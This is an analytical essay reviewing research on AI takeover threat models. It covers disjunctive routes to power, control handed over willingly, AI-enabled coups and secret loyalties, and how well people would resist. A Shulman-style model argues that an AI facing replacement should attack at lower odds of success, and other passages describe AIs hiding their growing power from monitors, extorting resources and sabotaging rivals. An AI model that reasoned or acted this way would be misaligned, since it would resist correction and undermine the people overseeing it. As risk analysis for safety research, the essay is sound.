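In the chapter's Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala says that an AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. A major advantage must be at least as likely, because an AI that could dominate the world could also do as much harm as a major advantage makes possible. A major advantage might also lead to a decisive one. Sotala suggests that a disaster could weaken institutions and make countries worse at planning together, so that the next AI to get out of control would face less opposition. An AI could also use the threat of a disaster to extort resources. It might get away with this if nobody could trace it, if it had allies, or if it controlled an organisation that nobody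 could attack without killing many bystanders.

But a disaster might unite governments and lead them to shut down the data centres that the next AI would need. Sotala's argument greatly lowers the estimate of what an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, but it lowers the estimate for a DSA only if the catastrophe leaves the world weaker and no more careful.

### How alternatives add up

Sotala lists nine ways an AI might become powerful and nine ways it might become free to act, such as exploiting a software flaw or getting its makers to release it. He also considers two levels of advantage and scenarios with one AI or several, which makes 324 combinations in total. Even if each combination seems improbable, the chance that at least one of them occurs may be fairly high.

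When any one route is enough, the total probability is at least that of the likeliest route, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. It can't be higher than the sum of the routes' probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five routes to a takeover and each has a 10% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

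They probably aren't independent. If an AI's owners monitor it well, it may be unable to release a pathogen, hack a power grid or bribe an official. Let *c* be the chance that conditions favour the AI, and suppose that no route works otherwise. Each route can still have a 10% chance overall, but the total becomes

*P* = *c* × [1 − (1 − 0.1/*c*)⁵].

| Chance that conditions favour the AI | Chance that each route works if they do | Chance that at least one route works |
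|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, five routes are no better than one. Many of Sotala's 324 combinations are related in this way. For example, a plan to escape and attack with a pathogen and a plan to escape and attack with malicious software both fail if the AI can't escape.

The calculation also counts routes that would work, whether or not an AI tries them. If an AI can't tell in advance which routes work, and one failure exposes it, its chance of success is still 10% however many routes there are. It gets the benefit of all five only if it can find out which ones work before committing to one, or if several AIs try different ones. Sotala says that defenders have to succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once, but this holds only if there are many attackers or if a single attacker can fail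 and try again.

### Control that people hand over

An AI would need far less if it never had to seize anything. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that people will willingly give AI control of important systems. MIRI is campaigning for a halt to AI development before AI becomes too powerful to control, though the essay represents only its author's opinions. The argument is that an AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would almost by definition be the best one available, and companies already connect the best AI they can get to anything that makes money or saves lives. In 2016, Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Once companies have made a gain like that, they expect to keep it. By the time an AI is dangerous, it will probably be running much of the economy.

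Competition also discourages companies from supervising their AIs. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other does what its AI recommends. If the AIs reliably trade better than people, the less careful firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn much more. It might also go bankrupt much faster. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 because of a fault in its software. Sotala cites the case as evidence that companies will accept such risks if the profits are large enough.

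Militaries have similar reasons to remove people from decisions. Sotala cites Sparrow's analysis of why governments want autonomous weapons. Enemies can jam the radio links that remote pilots depend on, underwater drones must keep working when they lose contact, and air combat is already close to the limits of human reaction time. Some missile defence systems give their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

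People can also remain formally in charge while an AI makes the decisions. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes so powerful that society cannot stop it, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages rival projects. An employee who has never known the AI to be wrong may not want to risk their job by disagreeing with it. In an early sign of this kind of deference, schools have dismissed teachers because a computer model rated them poorly, even when people could see likely reasons the rating was wrong.

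Deployment would meet several requirements at once, because the AI's owners would buy its chips, pay for its electricity, guard its data centres and eventually build its robots. Ten million copies could work openly for paying customers, though they could not hide in a secret headquarters. The AI economy might then outgrow the human one. Sotala describes a scenario by J. Storrs Hall in which AIs prefer to trade with one another because people are too slow, and the AI population grows from 30,000 human-equivalents to about five billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months. That is slightly faster than the world's stock of AI chips grew in 2025.

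However, MIRI's essay also observes that companies readily switch to a better AI, and that AI is making it cheaper to switch. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks or so, the AI that people trust with the power grid in spring may have been replaced by autumn. Control would pass through a series of AIs from competing companies, and none of them would have a DSA unless they worked together or one stayed in place long enough to use its position. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala suggests that an AI might do this by gradually acquiring a lot of power and later finding a way to make itself much more powerful.

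### Taking control back

If people hand over control voluntarily, they might be able to take it back. In its essay, MIRI accepts that switching off a dangerous AI would be physically possible but expects people to disagree about whether to do it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead. Shutting down an AI would cost far more, and some experts would say it was unnecessary.

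Giving up AI would also do more harm over time. The essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then 200 after it starts using AI. Going back to the old methods would then mean letting 100 more people die each week. Similarly, the imaginary factory made 100 machines a day with its AIs and would make only 20 without them, so it would lose 80 a day by switching them off. The loss would grow if the workers forgot how to do the AIs' jobs.

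A tribute to an inventor is weak evidence of what governments would do in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, many of them closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19, which was already killing people. But an AI planning a takeover could keep saving lives and making money until it was ready, so the reasons to switch it off might never be as obvious.

### Coups with few conspirators

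An AI could also gain power by helping people who want it for themselves. *AI-enabled coups* points out that, until now, even a dictator has needed soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes as one of the ways that security forces keep a government tied to human values. A government also can't mistreat its soldiers too badly, because they might overthrow it or let someone else do so. If machines replaced soldiers and police, both restraints would weaken, and better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grew.

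*AI-enabled coups*, a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how a small group could use such systems to seize power. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Three things would help them: personal loyalty from their institution's AI workforce, secret loyalties in AIs that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the report says that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce with the same hidden loyalty.

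*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with one of the report's authors, distinguishes three forms the coup might take: turning existing armed forces against the government, building a private AI-controlled army, and using AI to dismantle checks and balances after winning an election. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new AI before its release and eventually begin using it to gain power.

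These plotters are people, but an AI with its own goals could benefit from their plans. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with the power it seizes, and can't easily use other people to control the AI. An AI that was only pretending to be loyal could then keep the power. It would need to persuade a few ambitious people who already wanted its help, which is far easier than persuading an army to betray its country.

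Automated armies could also be vulnerable to outsiders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack can disable an enemy's forces or give the attacker control of them. An AI good enough at hacking might therefore acquire a robot army without building one.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent and finds it conceivable that an AI could organise a similar coup through remote coordination. President Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% only six months before the coup, so the case shows how fast a popular government can fall once its army defects. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could make an army defect, because the Chilean generals organised their own coup and their soldiers knew whom they were obeying.

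The requirements for this route aren't especially low either. Forethought assumes AIs that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. But the plotters don't need the cooperation of thousands of people.

### How well would people resist?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, expects human resistance to an AI that greatly outclassed humanity to be too weak to matter much. He imagines a political dispute between himself and a few dozen people with IQs of about 85. At best they might organise a small protest, probably in the wrong place, which he could ignore. He would read the relevant laws, find the one or two officials whose decision counted, and persuade them. He thinks humanity facing such an AI would be in much the same position as the protesters.

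The AI Wentworth describes might not intend any harm. He compares humanity to the Hawaii chaff flower, a plant that people wiped out by building things nearby, without giving it much thought. An AI that changed the environment for its own purposes could kill people in the same way, without having any hostile plans for monitors to find.

Another researcher replied that people, unlike the flower, will be watching for an AI that is gaining power. If they failed to notice, the most obvious explanation would be that the AI was hiding its growing power, which would require it to think about the people it was deceiving. Monitors might detect those thoughts. They could also ask the AI every few minutes whether its plans would disempower anyone. Wentworth doubted that people would know which questions to ask, or that the answers would reflect what the AI knew.

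The comparison with the protesters has another weakness. Wentworth wins because competent officials listen to him and carry out his decision. In a conflict between humanity and an AI, those officials, the police and the army are on the human side. The AI could still win them over one at a time, if it could keep them from comparing what it had told them. The evidence that AI systems are more persuasive than champion debaters makes this easier to believe.

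Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, is more optimistic about resistance. If an AI used force, people would probably try to shut it down, using whatever AIs they still controlled. Those AIs might be less advanced, but they could reduce its advantage. If several AIs were competing for power, people might also form alliances with some of them against others. An AI that expected this might decide, as countries often do, that trade was an easier and safer way to get what it wanted.

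Bales and Wentworth could both be right, because Bales describes what happens after an AI has openly used force, while Wentworth mostly describes what happens before anyone sees a reason to fight. How much resistance an AI has to overcome depends on how much of its plan it can complete before people recognise the danger. The routes through deployment and coups are attractive to an AI mainly because so much of the work looks like ordinary business or politics.

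### Attempts before success is likely

Estimates of what an AI would need usually assume that it waits until it can win. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to take over from the conditions under which an AI would rationally try. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently, and include takeover among the options it considers, and it must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI that only wants to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take months.

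Its incentives then have to favour an attempt. In Carlsmith's account, these depend on its chance of success, how much it would value the result, how bad failure would be, whether it objects to the methods, and what it could get by behaving well. Sotala uses a simpler model by Carl Shulman that covers most of this. Let *P* be the chance of success, and let *S*, *F* and *C* be the values that the AI places on success, failure and continued cooperation. It should attack if

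*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *C*.

When *S* is greater than *F*, this is the same as

*P* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 60. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough. If cooperation is still worth 60 but the AI expects mild consequences when it fails, so that failure is worth 50, the threshold is 20%.

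Rival AIs can lower the threshold too, because waiting gives the others a chance to move first. In what Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many fairly weak systems attack because they expect a more capable one to appear soon. Most of them fail, after doing catastrophic damage. If 20 AIs each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. In reality, people would be on guard after the early failures, which would make later attempts harder.

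An AI's motives matter more when its odds of success are low. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover assume an AI that could win very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could want almost anything and still find takeover worthwhile, and if it objected to lying or killing, it could look for a route that avoided both. If it had fewer routes and worse odds, a moderate dislike of those methods might stop it. For example, if an AI could succeed only by lying to its developers, training that made it reluctant to lie would deter it.

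One reader of Carlsmith's account argued that a takeover doesn't necessarily become more attractive as it gets easier. A very capable AI could also become extremely rich lawfully, so it would have less to gain from stealing everything else. Another reader replied that lawful methods could be just as dangerous. If AIs successfully lobbied for the right to build factories across the ocean floor, the waste heat might eventually boil the oceans without anyone breaking the law.

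### What these routes still require

Critics can answer that an AI that gains power through deployment still needs the chips, power stations and robots described in earlier sections, although companies would provide them over years or decades instead of the AI acquiring them in months. If Lee is right that machines won't be able to replace people for about 50 years, deployment will not make AIs independent any sooner. In the meantime, thousands of managers, auditors and engineers would have chances to notice that something was wrong.

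A coup gives its organisers control of one country. To dominate the world, they would still have to deal with the others, some of which have nuclear weapons. Coups are also often reversible. Chile, for example, returned to democracy in 1990. A government with a robot army might last longer, since it would have no soldiers who could turn against it, but it would first need to acquire the robots.

The word "power" can also leave unclear how much an AI has gained. Bales distinguishes three ways AIs could disempower people: by controlling them illegitimately, by taking away their ability to build good daily lives, or by depriving humanity of its influence over how civilisation develops. An AI that gives a company excellent advice may have a great deal of power and do none of these. An AI whose only goal is to complete a limited task also has little reason to direct the whole of civilisation,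 whereas one with goals that cover vast scales and long periods has much more. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would take an extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting one is speculative.

This reply is strongest while people can still withdraw what they have given the AI. They lose that option when they can no longer force the AI to stop, or when stopping it would do more harm than they are willing to accept. Either can happen without the other. A hospital may depend completely on an AI that any technician could switch off, while an army of robots could become impossible to switch off long before the economy depends on it.
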